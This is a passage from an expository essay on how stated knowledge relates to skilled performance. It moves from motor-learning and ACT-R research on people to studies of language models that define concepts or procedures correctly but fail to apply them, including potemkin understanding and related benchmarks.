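Here r was −1, 0 or 1 at random, so someone who entered 8 got back 5, 6 or 7. In a second version, the response depended on the attitude the participant had entered on the previous turn. People learned to control the computer in both versions, but only those in the first could accurately say how it worked. Hayes and Broadbent then changed the −2 to +2. The change caused more trouble in the first version for people who also had to produce random letters or digits, but more trouble in the second for people with no extra task. Since the extra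 task had opposite effects on the two versions, people seemed to use two different systems to learn them.

When Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993, the change affected both versions about equally, with or without the extra task. They suggested that Hayes and Broadbent had wrongly included people who had learned very little before the change.

Part of the difficulty is defining implicit memory. Reber (2013) points out that researchers who define it by the absence of awareness have to prove a negative. Defining it by the brain regions involved is precise but doesn't explain how it works. One way to find out is to observe what happens when it conflicts with an instruction.

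### A correct instruction that stops working

*An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) reported an experiment in which people were told exactly how to do a task and then got steadily worse at it. Eighteen people turned one wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen towards one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle. After they had practised normally for a while, the computer began to rotate the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise, so anyone who moved straight towards a target hit the next one round.

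One group made two movements like this and missed by about 45 degrees both times. The researchers then told them exactly what the computer was doing and how to counter it by aiming at the neighbouring target clockwise. Their errors immediately fell almost to zero. But as they continued, the cursor missed the target by more and more, always towards the neighbour they were aiming at. Afterwards they all said they had been frustrated, and none could explain what had gone wrong.

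Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation involves an internal model that predicts where each movement will send the cursor. If we measure angles clockwise from the correct target, it works like this:

1. The person wants the cursor to go to 0 degrees and, as instructed, aims at the neighbour at 45.
2. The motor system prepares the movement that would normally send the cursor to 45.
3. The internal model predicts that the cursor will go to 45.
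4. The computer takes off 45 degrees, so the cursor goes to 0. The person has hit the target, but the prediction was wrong by 45 degrees.
5. The motor system treats the wrong prediction as an error and sends the hand a little further clockwise on the next attempt, say to 47. The cursor now lands at 2.
6. The prediction is still wrong by 43 degrees, so the motor system makes another correction in the same direction, and the cursor lands further from the target.

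If the motor system has added a correction of *a* degrees, the cursor lands *a* degrees from the target, and the prediction is wrong by 45 − *a* degrees. Suppose each movement removes 2 per cent of the remaining prediction error. After ten movements, the person would miss the target by about 8 degrees. If nothing else interfered, the drift would stop only when the cursor reached the neighbouring target.

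Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers told people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, they missed by 19 degrees on average instead of 45, so they had already partly adapted to the rotation. After the researchers switched the rotation off and told people so, their movements were still off by an average of 14 degrees in the opposite direction. A habit of aiming at the neighbour doesn't explain this, because when the same people practised that aim without any rotation, they could go back to normal within one movement.

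A second group adapted to the rotation without any instruction. The two groups' early rates of adaptation did not differ reliably, and Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that adaptation is independent of what people are trying to do. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and the group without the instruction did adapt more by the end. Later research also suggests that strategy use and automatic adaptation affect each other. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* (2022) cites an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced automatic adaptation. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* proposes that both kinds of learning respond to the same errors, so when a strategy removes an error, less remains for automatic adaptation to correct.

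The instruction doesn't have to fail for good, either. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011), people who continued for longer eventually changed where they aimed to make up for the drift. People can also keep relying on a strategy over several days of practice. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021), 12 people practised with a 45-degree rotation for an hour a day and reported where they were aiming. On the first day, deliberate aiming accounted for about 28 degrees of their correction and automatic adaptation for about 17. On the fifth day, the figures were 31 and 14. Their performance was almost perfect, but it had not become noticeably more automatic.

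Still, a strategy doesn't replace gradual learning. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, had people practise reaching towards imaginary targets before they faced a rotated cursor. Participants told to use the same strategy in both tasks did better at the start, but they still had to adapt gradually. People can learn where to aim from an explanation, but they have to make the movements because the motor system adapts by comparing each movement's predicted result with its actual one.

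Mirror drawing probably involves more than the usual automatic corrections. If the pencil looks too far away, people usually pull it closer, but in the mirror this makes it look even further away. These corrections would have made H.M.'s drawing worse, so it is still unclear how he improved.

### How a stated fact becomes a rule for action

Many skills, such as arithmetic, depend very little on precise movement. The psychologist John Anderson developed a theory of how such skills form, and its current version, ACT-R, is a computer model of the mind. According to Conway-Smith, the theory builds on Paul Fitts's work of 1964 and describes learning as a gradual change from explicit strategies to automatic routines. ACT-R stores facts separately from condition-action rules, which have the form "if the situation is like this, do that". It stores a new instruction as a fact, which has no effect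 until a rule retrieves it and acts on it.

Suppose that a student has just learned how to add fractions and has to work out 2/3 + 1/5. She has no rules for fractions, but she does have general rules for following instructions. Two of them might be:

- If you have a task and don't know the next step, try to remember an instruction for it.
- If you have remembered an instruction to multiply two things, find those things in the problem and look up their product.

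She uses the first rule to retrieve the instruction "multiply the two denominators". She then uses the second to find the 3 and the 5 and retrieve the fact that 3 × 5 = 15. She has to repeat this routine for every step.

Anderson called the next stage knowledge compilation. When one rule retrieves a fact and another then uses it, ACT-R can merge them into a single new rule with the fact built in. The two rules above become:

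- If you are adding two fractions with different denominators and need the new denominator, look up the product of the old ones.

The student no longer has to remember the instruction, because the new rule does what the instruction said. After enough practice, she has a rule like this for each step:

| Step in 2/3 + 1/5 | What a beginner retrieves | What she retrieves after practice |
|---|---|---|
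| Find the new denominator | "Multiply the denominators"; 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Rewrite 2/3 | "Multiply the top by the same number as the bottom"; 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Rewrite 1/5 | The same instruction again; 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Add | "Add the tops and keep the bottom"; 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

Both students get 13/15, but the beginner retrieves eight things from memory and the practised student retrieves four. If each retrieval takes half a second, the practised student saves two seconds. She also makes fewer mistakes, since each retrieval is a chance to remember the wrong thing, and she no longer has to hold an instruction in mind while she multiplies.

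ACT-R can create a merged rule after a single use, but the student still needs practice because the new rule has to compete with the old ones. ACT-R chooses between rules according to how useful they have been, and a new rule starts with a value of zero. Each time the student repeats the old steps, the model recreates the new rule and moves its value a fixed fraction of the way towards the value of the rule it would replace. With the usual fraction of 0.2, the new rule reaches 20 per cent of the old rule's value after one repetition, 67 per cent after five and 89 per cent after ten. The choice is also slightly random, so the new rule takes over gradually, and the student's performance is uneven for a while.

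The theory also explains why people find a practised skill hard to describe. In ACT-R, a person can report what she retrieves from memory, which includes the results of rules but never the rules themselves. The practised student notices 15, 10, 3 and 13 coming to mind, but not the rule that triggered their retrieval. She can recite the original instructions if she still remembers them. Otherwise, she has to work through a problem slowly and describe what she sees herself do, which may be why some skilled people have to perform a task before they can explain it.

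Compiled rules can also make people rigid. *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students* applies Anderson's theory to people searching for medical information and points out that they find it increasingly difficult to pay attention to the results of individual steps and change their strategy. Similarly, a student who always multiplies the denominators to add fractions will turn 1/6 + 1/3 into 3/18 + 6/18 and get 9/18, although she could have just rewritten 1/3 as 2/6.

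A student can also learn the wrong rule from practice, especially when she learns from worked examples and has to guess what the teacher did. From 2² = 4, she might conclude that she should multiply the base by the exponent, and discover the mistake only when she gets 6 for 3². Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp (2026), in *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures*, built a computer model of such a learner. It looks first at the numbers and operations in the corresponding part of the previous line. In 87 per cent of cases, the model found the intended calculation before any other that gave the same number, compared with 27 per cent for a typical search in random order. The researchers haven't yet tested whether students narrow down the possibilities in the same way.

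Knowledge compilation explains the order of the steps in a physical skill better than it explains the movements. A new driver recalls "clutch down, move the lever, clutch up", and after some weeks a rule triggers each step without her recalling the words. The rule doesn't specify how fast to release the clutch. If she borrows a car with a stiffer clutch, she needs no new instructions and adjusts over the first few gear changes, much as people adapt to a rotated cursor.

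### When attention gets in the way

If practice removes the need to think about instructions, thinking about them again might harm performance. In 1992 the psychologist Rich Masters tested this with people who had never played golf. They made 400 practice putts over four sessions. One group studied detailed instructions on how to putt. Another received no instructions and had to call out random letters while putting, so they had little chance to work out rules. In a fifth session of 100 putts, Masters put them under pressure with money and an expert who was supposedly assessing them. The group that had called out letters continued to improve, but the group with instructions did not. Masters argued that anxious people try to control their movements with the rules they know, and that people who know fewer rules are less able to do this.

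A simpler explanation is that the letter group may have putted better in the final session because they no longer had the distraction of calling out letters. In 1996 Lew Hardy, Richard Mullen and Graham Jones tested this by having some learners keep calling out letters under pressure, and those learners still improved. But in 1998 Jim Bright and Olwyn Freedman found an improvement only when learners could stop calling out letters, although their learners had practised less than Masters's.

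In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had novices make about 270 practice putts in one of three ways: normally, while listening for a particular word in a recording, or in front of a video camera, after being told that experts would study the film. The researchers then offered each novice money for improving by 20 per cent, and said that a partner had already succeeded but would lose the money if the novice failed. Those who had practised normally or with the recording got worse, while those who had practised in front of the camera improved, possibly because they were used to paying attention to themselves. In another experiment, similar pressure helped people early in practice and harmed them later, as one would expect if attention helps learners who still rely on instructions but disrupts a skill that no longer needs them.

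In 2002 Beilock, Carr and two colleagues asked experienced golfers to say "stop" as they finished each swing. The golfers putted less accurately than when they listened for a tone. Experienced footballers dribbled more slowly with their right foot when they had to keep track of which side of it was touching the ball. The same instruction helped when they used their less practised left foot.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Most of these experiments had small groups, and the novices had practised for a few hours at most, so we can't infer much about professionals from them. In 2018 Elmar Kal and colleagues reviewed studies that compared learning with and without explicit rules. Many found no clear difference in how automatic the skill became, and many had a high risk of bias. More research has tested whether people do better when they focus on the effect of a movement, such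 as the path of the ball, than when they focus on their own limbs. Seven earlier reviews had concluded that they do, but in 2024 Brad McKay and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the average benefit almost disappeared after they corrected for unpublished negative results. Some kinds of attention probably disrupt some skills, but the typical effect may be small.

### Do experts think about what they are doing?

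The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went much further than the golf researchers and argued that experts don't follow rules at all. In passages that Stanley and Krakauer quote, he compares rules to training wheels on a child's bicycle. He thought that supposing an expert still follows the old rules unconsciously was as mistaken as supposing that the wheels are still there, but invisible, once the child can ride without them. He and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A person at the fourth stage sees what the situation calls for but still has to decide how to do it. An expert has met so many situations that she also sees how to do it.

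The Dreyfus brothers supported this with a demonstration. The chess master Julio Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own. This suggests that a good player can find good moves with little deliberate thought, but it doesn't show that Kaplan played as well as he would have without the numbers. Serious chess players also usually have much more than five seconds a move.

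Dreyfus also liked to mention Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player for the New York Yankees who became unable to make the easy throw to first base. He could still throw accurately when he had to act too fast to think. Dreyfus took this to show that thinking had ruined the throw. That may be right, but Knoblauch could also have been anxious for some other reason, and the anxiety may have caused both the thinking and the bad throws.

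Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, defends the opposite view in *Thought in Action* (2016). She argues that experts often think about what they are doing, including how they are moving, and that this generally doesn't harm their performance and may improve it. She objects that the golf and football experiments made people attend to something they would normally ignore. A golfer doesn't need to announce the end of her swing, and having to do so might distract her even if her usual thoughts about the swing help. Montero also points out that experts have more reason to concentrate in an important match than in a laboratory.

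Her objection is persuasive about the experiments, but much of her positive case rests on performers' accounts of themselves, which can be wrong. ACT-R suggests a position between hers and Dreyfus's. A tennis player may have compiled rules for hitting a drop shot and still decide to play one because she has seen her opponent standing too far back. Stanley and Krakauer use a similar example against Dreyfus. They say that if experts only reacted to what they saw, an expert would have the same relation to tennis that H.M. had to mirror drawing.

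Dreyfus's account also does not easily fit experts who are still improving. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, agrees with Stanley and Krakauer that athletes rely on knowledge of facts to maintain and improve their skills. A golfer rebuilding her swing has to think about the parts of a movement she has made thousands of times, and she may play worse for months before the new swing becomes automatic. After Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, experienced jumpers who wanted to copy him had to follow instructions again while they learned the new technique.

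## Can a language model that defines a concept apply it?

A high jumper who has only read about a new technique may be unable to perform it because jumping takes a trained body. That can't explain why a language model defines a concept correctly and then fails to use it, since both tasks only require producing text. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked the model what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The missing word had to rhyme with "out", but the model chose "soft".

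When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model answered no. It could state the rule and judge the rhyme, but it didn't combine the two when it completed the poem. The researchers use the term "potemkin", after the facades of Potemkin villages, for cases in which a model correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person but fails to use the concept. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers, so exams written for people may be invalid tests of models.

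### When does passing an exam show understanding?

A teacher judges whether a student understands what a haiku is from his answers to a few questions, since she can't test him on every poem. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this method works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get all his examples wrong in the same way, so one question may be enough to reveal the mistake.

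To make the argument exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It assigns 1 to every piece of text that the interpretation counts as valid and 0 to every other relevant piece of text. The text might be a poem or a proposed definition. There is one correct interpretation, f*. Let Fh be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set, S, is a set of questions, with none to spare, that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right:

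if f is in Fh, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A language model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f* on everything in a keystone set but differs from f* somewhere else.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. Suppose also that a model accepts any three lines totaling at most 17 syllables, a mistake no person makes.

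| Interpretation | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? | Accepts a 3-4-3 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that accepts up to 17 syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own because, among people, only those who understand haiku reject it. The model also rejects it and so passes the test, but it would accept the 3-4-3 poem. A teacher could instead use the first and third poems together. That test works equally well for people, and the model would have failed it.

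Keystones are valid tests of models if every interpretation that models might have (the set Fl) is also in Fh. Even if this condition fails, a model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions will score about 95 per cent on another sample from the same exam. But we can't safely infer that the model can do everything else we would expect of a person with that score.

This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't show that any particular exam question is a keystone. To measure how common potemkins are, the researchers had to choose a question to treat as one, and they chose asking for the definition. They wrote that they "have faith" that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it.

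### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

The test covered 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme, which pairs words with similar but not identical sounds. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with a plan because of what one has already invested in it.

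Seven models each defined every concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers looked at how well it did on three further tasks.

The classification task tested whether the models could tell examples of a concept from non-examples. The literary examples included poems from recent competitions, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists decided by majority vote whether a post showed a given bias.

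In the generation task, the model had to produce an example of the concept that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and containing the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change or complete something so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained the syllable pattern of a haiku, but it completed a first line ending in "man" by adding "Old", which made the line two syllables long instead of five.

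| Model | Classification rate in the paper | Classified wrongly | Generated wrongly | Edited wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
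| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The conference version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. That must be a mistake, because it lists the same rates for the seven models and none is below 0.47.

### Why the classification numbers look so high

For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues report twice the error rate:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The rate is twice the share of questions a model gets wrong, so a model that answers 75 per cent correctly has a rate of 0.5. The share is doubled because a model can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A rate of 0 means perfect performance, and a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the others, its rate would equal the share it guessed, since half of the guesses would be wrong. The overall rate of 0.55 is what we would expect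 if the models had known 45 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest.

The researchers doubled only the classification figures, so the models did get 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks wrong. One online critic mistakenly halved the figures for all three tasks. The critic also complained that the doubling inflates the failures and makes the table harder to read, which is fair as a criticism of the presentation. A reader who sees 0.55 for classification next to 0.40 for the other tasks may think the models were worst at classifying, although they gave the smallest share of wrong answers on that task.

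The scaling also assumes that guessing gets half the answers right. This holds for the literary and game theory questions, which had five true and five false examples of each concept. It holds for the bias questions only if each bias was present in about half of the posts. Otherwise a model could get more than half right by always giving the more common answer.

### Did the models fail because of the concept?

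The results for the separate domains suggest that much depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the classification errors come to about 21 per cent in game theory and 35 per cent for the biases. For generation the order is reversed, with failures in about 71 per cent of the game theory tasks and only 16 per cent of those about biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of its generation tasks for biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all of theirs in game theory. (Each model had at most nine generation tasks in game theory, so these are small samples.)

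Deciding whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a bias is partly a matter of opinion, and a majority of three psychologists may not settle the question. Writing a story in which someone shows the bias is easier, because the writer can make it obvious. In game theory, the right answers are clear, but producing an example can be hard.

In a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose at random between their actions, with probabilities such that neither can do better by changing their own. One task was to construct a game in which Player 1 chooses action A with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.7. For this to be an equilibrium in which Player 2 also mixes, her two actions must have the same average payoff. Suppose her first action gives her 7 against A and 0 against B, and her second gives her 0 against A and 3 against B. Her average payoff is then 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 from the first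 and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from the second. Player 1's payoffs must also make him indifferent between A and B.

Someone could define this kind of equilibrium perfectly and not know how to construct one. The definition describes a condition the numbers must meet but gives no method for finding them, just as "make a roux" gives the novice cook no method for making one. Some tasks also required every number in the game to be different, so a model could presumably fail by repeating a number in an otherwise correct example.

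The "soft" and "Old" mistakes are harder to explain this way. Neither task needs a clever method, and GPT-4o's answer to the follow-up question shows it could tell the two words didn't rhyme. The average failure rates include both mistakes like these and ones a knowledgeable person might easily make.

### Would people do better?

One objection is that people also recite definitions they can't use. Physics students pass exams without grasping the concepts, and many people who can define a paradox would struggle to write a good one. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it doesn't meet the paper's definition of potemkin understanding. The failures would still be real, but they wouldn't show that models misunderstand in ways that people don't.

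Giving people the same tasks would show whether the models' failures are unlike human ones, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't do this. They offer examples that they chose because people wouldn't normally make such mistakes. In one, the model Qwen2-VL had to add a line that would show the sunk cost fallacy, and wrote that the person didn't want to waste any more time arguing, which is close to the opposite of the fallacy. Such examples make it plausible that some of the failures are unlike human ones, but not that 28 or 40 per cent of them are.

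The researchers considered that a definition alone might be too weak a test, so they simulated longer exams in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more classification questions. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues report that their measure of understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions. They call this gain modest, though the score more than doubled. Ten correct answers in a row is also a strict standard. A model that gets each question right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time.

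The formal argument does not account for this kind of unreliability. It treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so a person who understands haiku perfectly but once miscounts the syllables would count as having the wrong interpretation. With people, we distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding by asking again. A model that fails one question in seven at random has a different problem from one that always fails the same questions, even if their error rates are equal.

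### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might also have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was an example of the concept. A model with a consistent idea, even a wrong one, should classify its answers the same way both times.

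GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31 per cent, while five of the other models did so in less than 7 per cent. The paper doubles these figures too, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.04 in game theory means it contradicted itself in 52 per cent of cases, slightly more often than chance. These contradictions are better evidence of a real fault than the disputed Reddit posts, because they don't depend on anyone else's opinion about what counts as an example.

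The researchers then used self-grading on a wider range of subjects. Whenever a model answered a question from a standard exam correctly, they had it do the following:

1. Write five more questions that test the same concept.
2. Answer each one.
3. Alter each answer so that it contains a subtle error.
4. Grade the original and altered answers in separate queries.

The model should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. The nine models gave the unexpected grade about 31 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as a potemkin rate of 0.62.

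The researchers call this a lower bound on the true rate. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding. But if the model accepts a wrong answer, it has made two mistakes that the procedure doesn't count. The procedure also misses cases in which the model writes a question unrelated to the concept.

That argument assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. But a model that accepted every answer would get a rate of 1, the same as guessing, even if all its original answers were right, because it would miss every altered one. Finding a subtle error in a plausible answer takes care as well as understanding, and the strict grading instructions required the model to reject an answer if any of its reasoning was wrong. The 31 per cent may therefore leave out some misunderstandings and include other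 kinds of failure.

### Has anyone repeated the test on newer models?

These models are all old now, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 32-concept test on models from 2026. The closest successor, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), uses visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* also tested whether five models could write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

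Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the usual format but passed all five new tasks on only 58 per cent of the puzzles. Part of the drop comes from requiring a pass on all five, since a model that passes each task about 80 per cent of the time will often fail at least one.

The program plays the part of the definition. Beger and colleagues also published how often a model that had written a correct program got the other tasks right. Over all five models, their counts give these failure rates:

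| Task | Wrong on public puzzles | Wrong on newly made puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a pair follows the rule | 7% | 19% |
| Produce a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Work backwards from the second grid | 10% | 30% |

The newly made puzzles are the fairer test, because developers have probably trained models on the public ones. But the models wrote only 128 correct programs for them, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 60 of those. The researchers checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle, so these puzzles have no human baseline either.

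Beger and colleagues emphasise that when a model's program was right and its answer to another task on the public puzzles was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time, which they take as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. However, a right program and a wrong answer will normally disagree, so a low figure is to be expected, and the failure rates in the table are more informative.

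Even those rates don't show that the models failed to apply a rule they had in front of them. Each task began in a fresh context, without the program the model had written earlier, so the model had to work out the rule again. It may sometimes have found a different rule that also fitted the examples. Nor could a model recite a definition from its training, as it could for a haiku. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct program for 67 per cent of the public puzzles but worked backwards correctly on 91 per cent, so on these puzzles stating the rule seems to have been the harder part. (The researchers tested each program on hundreds of grids and each backwards answer on only one, which accounts for some of the difference.)

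To check how much of the problem was ordinary unreliability, they also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. Trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while trying a single task five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. So most of the failures would have turned up without changing the task. Leaving out the task of producing a new pair made the two figures almost the same, at 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

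### A gap that a reminder can narrow

Much larger gaps appear when small models have to predict what people will do. For example, given a story about a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk, a model may correctly identify that she doesn't know the milk is sour but still predict that she will put it back. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small models on each step separately. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 identified what the characters knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time.

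Each question had two possible answers, and the model did much worse than chance, so it can't have been guessing. Perhaps it predicted what someone who knew all the facts in the story would do.

When the researchers added a reminder about the character's state of mind, the model's predictions were right 63.2 per cent of the time. This resembles the physicist who catches the ball once someone shouts "run back", since the reminder teaches no new skill and only prompts the model to use a relevant fact. Saxena and colleagues do not conclude that the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It still got more than a third of the predictions wrong, and a failure to use an available fact wouldn't fully explain those errors.

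The gap also varied widely between tests. In a test of following several people's beliefs through a story, it ranged from about 8 percentage points to slightly below zero. In a test of tracking changes in people's states of mind, the model Qwen 2.5 scored 7.3 points higher on questions that required applying its knowledge than on those that required identifying a state of mind.

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 newly coined Chinese expressions. Across models, it found cases in which a model described an expression correctly but failed a task that required manipulating it, and giving the models a few worked examples didn't fully solve the problem. This is evidence that the gap isn't limited to English or to poems and games, though another language model graded the descriptions.

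*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can reconstruct and apply the decision procedures of well-known investors, which are longer than the concepts discussed here. Its first results deserve little weight because Chen and Qu describe their run of four models as preliminary, different judges graded different models, and their figure for human performance is their own estimate.

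### Does written reasoning shrink the gap?

A model that writes out the rhyme scheme and checks each line against it might avoid answers like "soft". The 2025 results allow a rough comparison between two DeepSeek models: R1, which was trained to write long reasoning before answering, and V3, which was trained to answer more directly. When classifying examples from game theory, R1 was wrong about 9 per cent of the time and V3 about 24 per cent. R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples, and it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for V3.

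R1 contradicted itself about its own examples in 2 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent for V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so in less than 2 per cent. But in the wider self-grading test, both reasoning models did worse than comparable models without reasoning training. R1 gave the unexpected grade 25 per cent of the time and V3 19 per cent, while o3-mini did so 33 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 23 per cent. This may be because reasoning models write themselves harder questions or grade more strictly, but the paper doesn't test either explanation.

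A cleaner comparison uses the same model with and without written reasoning. Beger and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 both ways on the public puzzles:

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program for the rule | 48.0% | 66.8% |
| Judge pairs | 62.0% | 71.5% |
| Produce a new pair | 58.0% | 78.9% |
| Repair a faulty pair | 65.5% | 88.2% |
| Work backwards | 75.8% | 91.0% |

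Reasoning improved the model's programs by 18.8 points and its performance on the other four tasks by an average of 17.1, so the gap between stating the rule and using it hardly changed. These figures include puzzles for which the model's program was wrong. To find out whether reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has stated correctly, the researchers would have to compare only the puzzles for which its program was right both with and without reasoning.

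Reasoning can also fail to affect the answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that had been subtly altered to make them false. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. In some cases, a reasoning model wrote down the problem that made the definition false, dismissed it, and accepted the definition. The 78 cases include only failures by the reasoning models, so they don't show that reasoning does more harm than good.

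## Can a language model carry out a procedure it can state?

Unlike the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a procedure lists the steps to take, so failure to apply it is harder to excuse. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. It used the same two numbers as its example, and this time concluded that 9.9 is larger.

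This resembles a potemkin, but Zhang also tries to explain it. Zhang argues that a language model uses separate internal pathways to explain a procedure and to carry it out, so a correct explanation doesn't guide the calculation. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and proposes three causes.

### Separate pathways for explaining and doing

The first cause is the way models represent numbers. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang argues that the embedding for "9.11" blends its uses in sums, software version numbers and articles about the attacks of 11 September. Zhang tested this on LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, which completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Its embedding for "10" was also closer to "1" than to "9". This model's embeddings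 do carry unhelpful associations, but an embedding is only where processing starts, and the model may still treat "9.11" as a number once it has taken the surrounding words into account.

Zhang's second cause is how the network does arithmetic. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer gathers information from earlier parts of the text, a step called attention, and then transforms it with a smaller network. Zhang argues that attention can only combine information that is already there, so when the model reads "43 × 78 =", the smaller networks have to produce 3354. They can't multiply exactly, and Zhang concludes that training makes them memorise answers instead.

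This argument has gaps. Attention also transforms what it gathers, and a network that only has to pick the right digits can do so with a good approximation. A model can also write out the multiplication in smaller steps. Zhang accepts that writing out steps extends what models can compute but regards it as a workaround.

The experiment on this point doesn't settle much either. Zhang followed ten additions and ten multiplications through the layers of LLaMA2-7B and found that the model's internal state moved gradually towards its final form. One would expect this gradual movement whether the model was assembling an answer from memorised patterns or its layers were carrying out an algorithm in stages.

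The third cause, and the most important for the idea of separate pathways, is training. Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether that text explains multiplication or gives the answer to a problem, but it doesn't specifically reward using the explanation to get the answer. To look for a separation, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the procedure, an equation such as "56 × 76 = 4256", and a sentence such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. LLaMA2-7B-chat represented the explanations quite differently from the equations and sentences, which were closer to each other.

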